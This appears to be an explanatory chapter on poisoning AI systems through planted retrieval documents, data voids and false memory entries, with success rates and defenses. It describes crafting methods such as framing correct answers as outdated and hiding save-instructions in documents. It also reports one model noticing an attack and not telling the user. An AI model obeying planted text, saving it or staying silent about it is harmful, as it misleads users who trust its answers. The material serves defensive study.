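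Institutions don't always act in the user's interest. Spurrett cites slot machines that show near misses misleadingly often, which benefits the casino because players misjudge their odds. When a store's owner profits from its errors, users need someone independent of the owner to check it.

Even a well-meaning institution will miss some forgeries, but the user can sometimes catch one later, when the stakes become clear. Once the stranger on the phone asks for the tenant's card details, the possible loss, L, rises from a wasted call to whatever the stranger could take, while hanging up to find the old invoice still takes her about a minute.

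## How planted documents change an AI system's answers

Few people will check an assistant's answer against an original record, such as an old invoice, so a false document among the assistant's sources can easily affect what they believe. Deliberately planting such documents is called retrieval poisoning, and one document is often enough. The attack works best on questions that few other documents answer, because most defenses then have little to compare the false document with.

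### The two conditions

A planted text changes an AI system's answer only if the system retrieves it when someone asks the target question and the language model then answers from that text rather than from the other passages.

Suppose the welcome pack in the landlord's folder says the bicycle shed locks at 10 p.m. As a joke, a neighbor who can upload notices adds one that says 8 p.m. The tenant then asks the question box, "When does the bike shed close?" The system scores every chunk against her question and fetches the top three. The notice scores 0.93, the welcome pack 0.91, and a clause about bicycle theft in the insurance policy 0.78. The model receives all three and has to answer from two different closing times. If it answers 8 p.m., the tenant hurries home unnecessarily.

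The joke could have failed at either step. If the notice had been mostly about the laundry room, with one line on the shed, three other chunks might have scored higher, and the model would never have seen it. If the system had fetched the notice but the model had trusted the welcome pack more, the tenant would have received the right time. The chance of success is therefore a product:

P(false answer) = P(fetched) × P(false answer, if fetched)

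If the system fetches the notice for 90% of the ways people ask about the shed, and the model follows it in 60% of those cases, the joke works 54% of the time.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out these two conditions and tested what happens when a text meets only one of them. When they planted texts that matched the question but contained no answer, the system fetched nearly all of them but gave the false answer only 3% of the time. When they planted false statements without tailoring them to the question, the system fetched about half and gave the false answer 69% of the time. With texts written to meet both conditions, it gave the false answer 97% of the time.

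### Five texts among millions

In the main experiments, Zou's team planted five texts for each target question. They used three public collections, with 100 factual questions for each, and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to every question. They assumed the attacker could not read the collection or query the model. The table shows the results with PaLM 2, a Google model of that time.

| Collection | Texts in it | Right answers before the attack | Attack success rate |
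|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

Across eight models, including GPT-4, the attack success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. These figures are slightly too high because a program counted any reply that contained the false answer as a success. When the researchers checked GPT-4's replies to the Natural Questions dataset by hand, the rate fell from 97% to 92%.

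Five planted texts in a collection of 2.7 million were enough to change the model's answers because it read only the five best matches. About 96% of those came from the attacker, so the model usually had no clean texts to read. When the system fetched more than five texts, the extra ones were clean and the attack worked less often.

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) mainly criticise PoisonedRAG for working only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those fetched. They argue that planting so many would be costly and risky for a real attacker. They checked 50 of the Natural Questions and found that, for most, fewer than three of the five fetched texts supported the right answer, so five planted texts would easily outnumber the correct ones.

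They then limited the attacker to one text per question, and PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 48% to 83%, depending on the model and the collection. That is much lower than before, but still high for an attack that supposedly needs a majority, so the criticism seems overstated. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, succeeded 84% to 98% of the time under the same limit. It worked about as well when the system fetched 30 texts instead of five.

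CorruptRAG does better because its text also counters the documents that give the right answer. It presents the right answer as out of date and the false one as the latest information, and language models tend to favor information that looks recent. This attack is hard to guard against because honest corrections look the same. If the landlord really changed the shed's closing time, the new notice would also contradict the welcome pack and state that the old time no longer applied. A system that ignored every such notice would be safe from this attack, but it would also keep giving people the old closing time after a real change.

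### Results with a newer model

The models in those two papers are now old. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) repeated the CorruptRAG attack on GPT-5-mini, using 921 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and one planted text for each. Korn kept only questions for which the ten best matches in the clean collection included the right evidence, so the model nearly always had correct evidence alongside the false text.

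The attack still worked on 81.9% of the questions that the ordinary fetch-and-answer design had answered correctly without it. But the rate depended heavily on how the system used the model. In the most resistant design, called a recursive language model, the model writes small programs to search everything in the collection on a topic and can compare many passages. There the attack worked 24.4% of the time. Both designs were right about 92% of the time without an attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown that one was more resistant.

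Korn also planted a plainly written passage that stated the wrong answer. It stands in for an accidental error, such as an old policy that someone forgot to delete. The crafted text did more damage, and in three of the four designs most of the difference arose after the system had fetched the text, from the effect of its wording on the model's answer. A company that tests its question-answering system on outdated or mistaken documents may therefore overestimate how well it would handle a document written to deceive it.

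However, the planted texts were not tailored to any of the designs, so an attacker who knew about the recursive one might do better than 24.4%. The passages also came from Wikipedia, so GPT-5-mini may have learned many of the answers in training, which would have helped it resist the planted texts. It has no such knowledge to help it answer a question about the landlord's bicycle shed.

### Why the open web is easier to enter

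To poison the landlord's folder, someone needs permission to upload, help from an insider, or control of a source that feeds it. An assistant that reads its user's email is easier to reach, since a stranger can write to her and the assistant may copy what it reads into its notes. The open web has almost no barriers, because anyone can publish a page or comment on a forum. Zou's team cites what it calls a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

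Getting a page fetched is harder, because it competes with everything else on the web and the attacker doesn't control the search engine. An attacker can get around this by altering a page that AI systems already use. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examines agents that run dozens of searches and combine the results into a long report. Even with so many searches, the same few pages that anyone can edit or add to kept coming up across 176 questions on 11 topics. One agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

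The researchers intercepted search results before they reached three open research agents and added a short text to one of the returned pages, without changing any live page. As few as 13 added words were enough to influence a report. The agents' searches returned the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and when they did, 38% to 51% of the reports mentioned whatever the text promoted. Multiplying these rates, as in the formula above, gives a mention in roughly 22% to 39% of all runs. In one example, a sentence added to a Reddit post praised a Mexican restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist, and the report listed it as "highly recommended". In a test with 460 risky questions about supplements, reports recommended an invented compound 10% of the time.

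The sources AI answers draw on may add to the problem. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above them, for 11,500 queries. The summaries drew less on popular, government and educational websites. On average, only 18% of all the sources returned for a query appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. The summaries' sources also changed more than the ordinary results did when the researchers repeated a query, so a planted page might appear for one user but not the next.

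### Questions with few good sources

Researchers call a topic a data void when a search for it finds little or no reliable material. Data voids make both conditions easier to meet, because a planted page competes with few other pages in the search results and nothing contradicts it once the model reads it.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested this on the live web. They invented 56 harmless claims, for example that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and checked that ChatGPT could find little or nothing about each before publishing one page per claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones, producing 504 answers. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always with a citation.

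The result depended mainly on where the page was:

| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site more than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| A new site submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| A new site left for search engines to find | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Publishing a page is not enough to change an AI system's answers. Features that marketers recommend for getting AI systems to cite a page made no detectable difference. Claims attached to a recent event were the most effective. Conspiracy theories were the least effective, perhaps because models respond more cautiously to loaded questions.

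The 31% also includes answers that cited the page but expressed doubt about it. Guerra's team found a warning in about 27% of the answers that used or cited a planted page. The other 109 answers, or 22% of all 504, repeated the invented claim without a warning. The page appeared in 28% of answers to skeptical questions and 34% of answers to excited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Warnings were clearly more common after skeptical questions, but still appeared in only 41% of the answers that used the page, compared with 16% after neutral questions.

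These users were also asking the question that the attacker wanted them to ask. Each question contained the invented term or claim, as if someone had mentioned it in a forum and urged people to look it up. When the researchers added more of the page's wording to the neutral questions, the page appeared more often with all three systems. Someone who tries to check a strange claim by searching for it in the same words may therefore end up with the attacker's page.

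#### False claims that reporters and researchers planted

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested this with a joke article. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) reports that Germain spent 20 minutes writing it for a personal website. The article ranked tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a championship that doesn't exist, and put Germain first. Germain told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the site doesn't get much traffic, but Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) notes that Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Futurism explains that the test worked because the models' training data had nothing on the subject, so they had to search for it.

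ChatGPT later stopped naming Germain as champion. When Gizmodo pressed it for real information, its answer mentioned the claim but called it fake. That correction came after worldwide publicity, which most planted pages never get.

A Swedish team ran a longer test with an invented disease, bixonimania. In early 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published two blog posts and two research reports about it, under a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". The reports also referred to *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*, so almost any human reader would have noticed they were fake. But Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity treated the disease as real, according to Futurism. ChatGPT described it to the journal *Nature* as probably made up, then a few days later as real. This may not be pure retrieval poisoning, because the reports were online long enough for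 companies to have included them in training data. If companies did include them, deleting the pages would not remove the claim from models that had already learned it.

False pages can mislead professionals too. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes finishing a story for ProPublica and suddenly fearing that it had missed something major. A real company's fictional website and Google's unreliable AI answers caused the fear. Rereading the AI's answer would not have revealed that the phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company were the same as those of a Houston baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office.

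#### Political sites

Researchers disagree about whether political groups already influence chatbots by publishing in bulk. In a 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, warned that pro-Kremlin websites were spreading false stories online for chatbots to pick up. Alyukov and colleagues disputed this the same year in the *HKS Misinformation Review*. According to Guerra's team, they attributed the Kremlin-linked sites in chatbot answers to data voids rather than a flood of disinformation.

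The two explanations call for different remedies. If volume is the cause, search companies should find and block the networks. If voids are the cause, blocking one network leaves the gap for the next, and publishing reliable pages on neglected questions would be more useful. The experiment by Guerra's team partly supports Alyukov's explanation, because one page was often enough. But the team didn't test many pages on one topic, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of volume. A network that publishes on thousands of subjects will also fill many voids, even if its operators don't know where they are.

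In a more recent case, described in Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races. In 19 answers, about half the total, ChatGPT cited a network of sites that look like local newspapers but promote Democratic candidates. One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in his district care about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first and linked to the Beacon. NPR could not find out who runs the sites. Such stories can slant an answer even if they are true, and few other outlets are likely to have compared the candidates' plans on affordability. A reader who clicked the link would have found a page that supported the answer.

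#### Making a void to order

An attacker can create an information gap by inventing a term that only planted pages explain. In a test described in *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), researchers added three pages about portable power stations to a closed collection of product reviews. The first introduced an invented measure of quality. The other two, a technical explainer and a laboratory report, both rated one product far ahead on that measure. Kimi-K3, a recent Chinese model, found the first page and the explainer in its opening round of searches, then searched for the measure by name and found the laboratory report. Its final report ranked the product first, although the product led on none of the four ordinary criteria.

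Looking up an unfamiliar term, as a careful researcher would, led the agent deeper into the attacker's material because nobody else had written about the measure. This was a single run, so it shows that such an attack can work but not how often. Still, it suggests that letting an agent search more won't always protect it. The design that read most widely did best in Korn's experiment, but every question in that experiment had true evidence to find.

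### Filtering out suspicious texts

The simplest defense is to keep untrustworthy material away from the model, for example by having deep-research agents ignore every page the public can edit. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that this blocks their attack but makes the reports worse, because forums and Wikipedia hold much of what people want to know. They also tried simple software that looks for anomalies in the fetched text or the finished report, but it did not reliably find the planted material.

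Filters do better against cruder attacks, such as planted texts that contain a command to the AI system, which is unusual in an ordinary document. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model as a detector, it caught 95% of these attacks and falsely flagged only 1% of clean cases. CorruptRAG's texts make a false claim in ordinary prose, without a command. The same detector flagged clean cases more often (20%) than CorruptRAG attacks (10%), so its d′, the measure used earlier for altered word lists, was about −0.4.

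Other simple measures made little difference. Rewording the user's question before the search lowered CorruptRAG's success rate from 97% to 91%. Adding a warning to the model's instructions left it at 94%.

### Comparing passages with one another

If a filter can't recognize a false passage by examining it alone, the system can compare it with others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried giving the model more texts with correct information. PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted text fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%. CorruptRAG's planted text includes an explanation for why other texts disagree with it, so adding more of them weakens the attack less. The defense also requires a supply of correct texts, which the system's operator may not have for the question under attack.

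Another design, MADAM-RAG, makes disagreement explicit. A separate copy of the model reads each fetched passage, and the copies then debate the answer over several rounds. In Korn's version, this system seemed to detect contradictions more often than the other designs, although the program that counted them was wrong about half the time. It was much worse at resolving them. Even when the collection was clean, it failed to answer 41.4% of the questions. Korn warns that the original version may do better, because the new one used a different model and passed the copies' arguments along in a different form.

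### Answering from each passage separately

A debate also lets a persuasive false passage influence the copies that read true ones. To prevent this, a system can answer the question from each passage separately, then combine the answers, for example by a vote. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, mention one such system, RobustRAG, which uses voting to limit the effect of planted texts.

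Isolation makes a guarantee possible, because a planted passage can change only its own vote, however cleverly someone wrote it. In a simple version, suppose that without an attack v of the fetched passages would give the right answer, and at most w would agree on any one wrong answer. An attacker then gets m planted passages into the fetched set. At worst, each one pushes out a passage with the right answer and adds a vote for the wrong one. The right answer still wins if v − m is greater than w + m, or:

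v − w > 2m

If five fetched notices give the shed's closing time as 10 p.m. and none gives another time, the system is guaranteed to withstand two planted notices but not three, because 5 is greater than 2 × 2 but less than 2 × 3.

The condition is hard to meet. For most of the 50 questions that Zhang and Chen's team checked, fewer than three of the five fetched texts supported the right answer. Even when v is 2 and w is 0, one planted text could produce a tie, so for most of those questions the guarantee would not hold against a single planted text. In a data void, v is zero, so the planted page determines the answer. The landlord's folder is almost as vulnerable, because a well-kept collection tends to state each fact only once. Fetching more passages helps only if the extra ones also contain the answer.

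Answering from each passage separately also has drawbacks. The system has to run the model once for every passage, and it can't answer a question that needs one fact from the lease and another from the insurance policy. The guarantee also protects whatever answer would have won without the attack, even if it is wrong. If four old notices give last year's closing time and one gives the correct time, last year's time will win.

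### Looking inside the model

RevPRAG, the defense that Tan's team proposes, detects poisoned answers by examining the model's own activations, the lists of numbers that each of its layers produces as it processes a prompt. The researchers recorded the activations at the last word of the prompt, just before the model began its answer, for both right answers and false ones caused by planted texts. They then trained a second, smaller network to tell the two apart. It caught about 98% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the right ones. RevPRAG doesn't change how the system searches or answers, so it doesn't affect the quality of the replies.

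A detector with a 1% false alarm rate can still be a nuisance when attacks are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is poisoned. Out of 100,000 answers, the detector would catch 98 of the 100 poisoned ones and also flag about 999 good ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right. People who see that many false warnings may learn to ignore them.

The test was also fairly easy. The models were small and are now old, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. In the standard setup, the planted texts followed PoisonedRAG's method, with five for each question, and the detector was trained on attacks of the same general kind. Tan and colleagues say that operators can retrain it on new attacks, but they need examples first. The comparison left out honest mistakes, so it is unclear how the detector would classify an answer based on a merely outdated notice.

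The detector's performance may also depend on whether the model learned the correct fact in training. In one of the team's examples, a planted text names Fuji as the world's highest mountain. A model that has learned about Everest may process that text differently from a text that contradicts nothing it has learned. If the detector relies on that conflict, it could fail on a closing time or an engineer's phone number, which no model learned in training. The tenant could not run the detector herself, because it needs the model's activations and a user of a commercial assistant sees only the reply.

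## How false entries get into an assistant's memory of its user

A single exposure can put a false entry in an assistant's memory that affects many conversations and often looks like something the user said. In one set of tests, attacks hidden in documents changed an assistant's later replies in 41% to 74% of cases when the user raised a related subject. Some defenses stop most of the attacks researchers have tried on them, but they can also make the assistant question or lose legitimate facts.

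### One exposure, many conversations

Suppose the tenant has her assistant summarize her email. In November it reads a message that seems to come from her heating engineer's firm and mentions a new phone number, 555-0124. The assistant summarizes the message and also changes its own note to "User's heating engineer: 555-0124". The tenant deletes the email. When her heating fails in January and she asks for the engineer's number, the assistant gives her the one in its note.

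A forged notice in the landlord's folder would have to rank above other documents every time someone asked about the boiler, whereas the email had to work only once. The landlord could also find the forged notice and remove it. The assistant's note reads the same whether the tenant dictated the number or a stranger sent it.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested very similar attacks through emails and calendar invitations. In one, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later writes to the attacker instead. Across five memory designs and four language models, the agents saved the false information about 98% of the time and acted on it about 60% of the time. The 98% figure is high partly because these agents save nearly everything they read.

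Attackers can also invent facts about the user. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, call this sleeper memory poisoning, because the entry may go unused until a suitable conversation occurs. When they gave assistants a memory with an invented personal fact, such as a health condition or money trouble, the fact influenced 23% to 54% of later conversations, depending on the model. About half of those conversations were unrelated to it.

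### Three stages

A memory attack works only if the system saves the false entry, retrieves it in a later conversation, and then acts on it. The overall chance is the product of the three:

P(success) = P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(acted on, if retrieved)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the assistant saves the false number and a 90% chance that it then retrieves the note when the tenant asks about her heating. It may also have kept the old number, so suppose that when it retrieves the note, it gives her the false number half the time. The attack then succeeds 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 36% of the time.

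That 36% is the chance for one later conversation. Once the assistant has saved the note, each conversation about heating gives the attack another 45% chance (0.9 × 0.5). Over five such conversations, the chance that it works at least once is 0.8 × (1 − 0.55⁵), or about 76%. This assumes that the conversations are independent, which they probably aren't, since a model that ignored the note once may do so again for the same reason. In that case, the true figure would be between 36% and 76%.

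Under the formula, halving the chance at any stage halves the total, so a defense can help at any stage. An assistant that does little to screen what it saves can still be fairly safe if it carefully screens what it acts on.

### Measuring the stages

Pulipaka's team measured all three. They made 700 pairs, each of an ordinary document, such as a news article or legal filing, and a false memory that an attacker might want the assistant to save. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant told the user, for example by making it favor a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did, such as where it sent files. One AI model wrote hidden instructions and another criticized them until the researchers had wording they could attach to any document. The assistant then answered an ordinary question about the document.

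When the assistant itself decided what to save, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories meant to change its conversation, Kimi-K2.6 saved 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. Of those meant to change an agent's actions, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% and Kimi-K2.6 saved 81%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 6.5%. The wording mattered a great deal, since a simpler attack that put the false memory in an invented user review worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time.

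The researchers also followed some attacks from start to finish. The table shows the results for false memories meant to change the conversation, in cases where the user later asked about a related subject. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. Each percentage in the middle columns is based only on the cases that passed the previous stage.

| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Used in the reply | Overall |
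|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% |

GPT-5.4 saved almost everything but often left it out of its replies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved less but used most of what it retrieved, so its overall rate was higher. But for false memories aimed at an agent's actions, Claude's overall rate was only 3%, because it rarely saved them, while the other four models ranged from 60% to 66%.

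The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* also gives a figure of 60% to 89%. According to the paper's results, this is how often, on related tasks, agents acted on a false memory after retrieving it. The introduction describes it as how often agents retrieved the false memories, but that rate was 94% to 98%.

#### When the subject is unrelated

False memories had little effect when the user asked about something else. The overall rate fell to 1% or less for conversations and 5% or less for agents' actions. But these low rates depended on how the system retrieved memories. Many systems fetch a fixed number of the most similar entries, even if none is very similar. With that method, systems retrieved false memories about an agent's work in nearly all unrelated tasks, and the researchers estimate that the overall rate could reach 27.5%.

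This makes a false phone number hard to discover by accident. The tenant could use her assistant for recipes and train times all winter and not see the note until her heating fails.

#### Whether the user hears about the attempt

Assistants that resist an attack don't always tell the user about it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved nothing from a document containing a false memory meant to change its conversation, it openly refused or warned about the hidden instruction 42% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so in fewer than 1% of such cases. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the attack in its private reasoning, then answered the user's question without mentioning it. It didn't save the false memory, but the user had no reason to distrust the document or its sender.

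The researchers also tried some attacks on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The team chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that such attacks can also work on real products, but not how often a new one would succeed.

### Four ways to write an entry

A false entry doesn't need a hidden command. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, identify four ways in which agents come to write to their memory:

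- The agent reads an instruction to remember something and obeys it.
- The agent has standing orders to save anything useful, and judges that a passage qualifies.
- A conversation grows too long, and the agent saves a summary of it.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure to follow next time.

Only the first route requires an instruction to save. A false phone number in the tenant's email could enter by the second route just because phone numbers are useful. It could enter by the third if the agent condenses a morning's work into a few lines and leaves out who supplied each fact. Summaries also tend to keep whatever appears often, so an attacker can repeat a claim to make it seem important.

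Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, to compare agents. They ran two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on the same language model. Hermes saved the false entry in 66.67% of cases on average, compared with 34.25% for OpenClaw. The gap was widest for false statements written as ordinary facts, which Hermes saved 64.5% of the time and OpenClaw 8.33%.

Hermes writes to memory more readily than OpenClaw and loads its saved notes into every new session. OpenClaw reads its notes only when it searches them. After saving a false entry, Hermes acted on it 64.7% of the time and OpenClaw 17.4%. Multiplying the saving and acting rates for each type of attack, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of roughly 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw.

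These results support the view that saving memories readily raises the risk, but they don't establish how much of the difference it causes, because the two agents also differ in other ways. The researchers also tested only one language model. The features that make Hermes easy to poison also make it convenient, because an agent that saves more and automatically rereads what it saved needs fewer reminders. ChatGPT's background process also saves details without a direct request, but the researchers didn't test it.

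Newer models seem better at resisting commands than plain statements. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, gave six models planted documents about details such as suppliers' bank accounts. Some contained blunt orders to ignore an earlier setting, and others just stated a new value. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, saved something from 12% of the blunt documents and 53% of the plain ones. The sixth, Llama 4 Maverick, saved something from every document. The plain documents look much like honest corrections, as do the planted documents that pose as updates.

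### How one entry becomes several

After an assistant saves a false note, some of its later notes may repeat the falsehood. Suppose the tenant calls the false number in January and the assistant records, "User called heating engineer on 555-0124 about cold radiators". If she later finds the November note and deletes it, the January note still has the number.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November 2026, distinguishes "persistence", when a false entry stays in memory and comes up again, from "propagation", when false material spreads into new or previously clean entries. The researchers ran 155 series of up to 60 tasks each, in areas such as banking and travel. In most runs, they added false text to something the agent read during the first task, then let it carry on as usual.

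The table shows the share of runs in which the false text changed the agent's behavior in at least one later task. The first two columns of results come from 93 series, each in a single area. For the second column, an AI model rewrote the false text to suit each memory system. The last column comes from 31 series that mixed several areas and began after about 48 earlier conversations. Each of these was tested with four versions of the attack.

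| Memory system | Basic text | Improved text | After a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

None of the five systems was immune in the main tests. Letta had no later failures when its memory already held a long history, apparently because the false text rarely reached the part of memory that the agent always sees. A user who has had an assistant for years may therefore be somewhat harder to attack than these experiments suggest. But the last column also covers a different mix of tasks, so the long history may not explain the whole drop.

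With the improved text, when a system retrieved false material for a later task, that material included at least one copy of the original 37% to 63% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries could make a false instruction look like an established practice. A user could be misled in the same way if she searches her assistant's notes to confirm a number, finds it three times, and doesn't realize that all three entries came from one email.

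The memory systems also differ in what they return to the agent. Graphiti saved some version of the false text in nearly every run but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the text exactly but left it out of the facts it returned. So a user who inspects everything in storage may find a false entry that has never affected an answer.

### Recommendations that companies try to plant

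Ordinary businesses have already tried to insert promotional entries into assistants' memories. In February 2026 Microsoft described a technique that uses "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking one opens an assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

Microsoft's security researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software makes it easy to add such buttons to a website, and its promoters describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

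These numbers are good evidence that companies are trying to influence assistants' memories. They probably leave out many attempts, since buttons that appear only on web pages wouldn't show up in email traffic. But they don't show that the attempts work, because Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Microsoft demonstrated the technique with an invented website, and says that some of the behavior people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred after it improved its protections.

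A saved entry could plausibly affect an assistant's later answers. In experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues, false memories that promoted a product influenced 20% to 51% of later conversations. But the researchers stored those memories themselves, and a note that the user prefers a brand may influence an assistant more than a note that a website is trustworthy.

The buttons also get around a common defense, in which systems try to trust what the user types and distrust what comes from a document. The link puts its request in the user's own message, so an assistant that relies on this distinction could take the request as the user's wish.

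### Defenses and their costs

#### Keeping the user's words apart from documents

The simplest defense is to tell the model not to save anything from a document unless the user confirms it. Pulipaka's team found that a short instruction like this stopped every attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro but hardly any on GPT-5.4, which still saved 96.8% of the false memories meant to change its conversation. A longer instruction, which an AI system had refined through repeated testing, reduced that rate to zero. Putting clear markers around the document worked well for some models and badly for others.

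An attacker who knows the defense can get more false memories saved. When the researchers designed new attacks against the longer instruction, the share that Kimi-K2.6 saved rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

The instructions seemed to have almost no downside. In 840 trials where users directly asked the assistant to remember something, it saved an entry 99.9% of the time, and the entry matched the request about 95% of the time. But none of these trials included a document, so they didn't test whether the instructions would also stop the assistant from saving true facts from the user's email. For many people, saving those facts is a large part of what makes the memory useful.

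#### Screening entries

Software can also check each text for signs of an attack. In tests by Pulipaka's team, one model detected 99.9% of attacks hidden in documents and flagged no clean documents. But each of those attacks followed one of 20 patterns, and most contained fairly obvious instructions.

Screening catches far fewer false entries when they are ordinary statements. Dash and colleagues tested a detector called PromptArmor, which caught 84% of attacks with explicit signs, such as commands, and 42.5% of those that read like normal facts or records. Torres and colleagues used it with a different language model and found a steeper drop, from 85% for commanding emails to 6% for polite ones. In *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026), a screen blocked none of 360 planted memories. Ranking memories partly by how trustworthy their source was worked no better than having no defense.

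Torres and colleagues had more success with a system that judges each entry by its source and possible harm as well as its wording, and checks it again when the agent retrieves it. The strictest version reduced the average success rate of their attacks to below 12% with three of the four language models, and to 20% with the fourth. The agents did nearly as well as before on questions and tasks from a simulated work week. The attacks were not designed to get past this defense, and the experience with Kimi-K2.6 suggests that attacks designed to do so could succeed much more often.

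Screening can also hide true memories. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defenses on ordinary conversations without attacks. One defense reviewed memories just before the agent used them. It dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 15% of questions lost at least one. Bhowmik examined 50 of the dropped memories and found only two whose content justified removal.

The drops had no detectable effect on accuracy, probably because the agent retrieves ten memories per question and rarely needs them all. Losing an entry could still matter to someone who depends on it. The four defenses together used only 4.5% more tokens, the units of text that models process. One of them, a rule that blocked everything not from the user, never blocked anything because the test treated every line as the user's, so the test doesn't show how the rule would affect assistants that read email.

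#### Asking the user

An assistant can also ask the user before it relies on a fact that came from an outside source. Motwani tested this in a simulated office with 60 work sessions. The software labeled each memory as from either the user or an outside document. In one version, the model saw the labels and could decide how to use them. In the other, the software blocked any payment or message that relied on an outside memory until the user approved it. The table shows how often planted items led to a wrong action.

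| Model | No defense | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Labels alone were nearly enough to make four of the models safe. Enforcement made the others safe too, except when the simulated user approved a false item, which it did one time in ten. The attacks were simple and did not adapt to the defense.

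When there was no attack, enforcement lowered the share of requests that every model completed correctly without involving the user to 86%, from between 89% and 100%. The drop came from true facts in outside documents, such as a supplier's new bank account. The assistant had to ask the user about each fact the first time it mattered, and then treated it as something the user had said. There were 15 such facts and 105 relevant requests, so 14% needed the user's help. If the tenant's assistant relied on 15 outside facts over 1,000 requests, it would interrupt her for only about 1.5% of them.

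Other designs interfere more with legitimate requests. When the labels were visible but not enforced, the system sometimes merged the user's own answer with an outside note and marked the result as untrusted. The more careful models then asked the same question again and completed only 70% to 75% of requests on their own. Motwani also cites a study by Cerruti and colleagues in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

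How well asking works depends on the person who answers. Motwani's simulated user always knew the right details, but the tenant may have forgotten her engineer's number. If the assistant asks her to confirm 555-0124, she might compare it only with the November email, or approve it without checking, as people often do with requests that interrupt them. When the simulated user instead approved half of the false items, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

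### What users can see and delete

Other assistants besides ChatGPT and Gemini also let users inspect their saved memories. As of February 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot users could open a list of saved memories in the personalization settings, delete entries one by one, or turn the feature off. The version of Claude that Pulipaka's team reconstructed from leaked instructions had commands to view, add, replace and remove memories.

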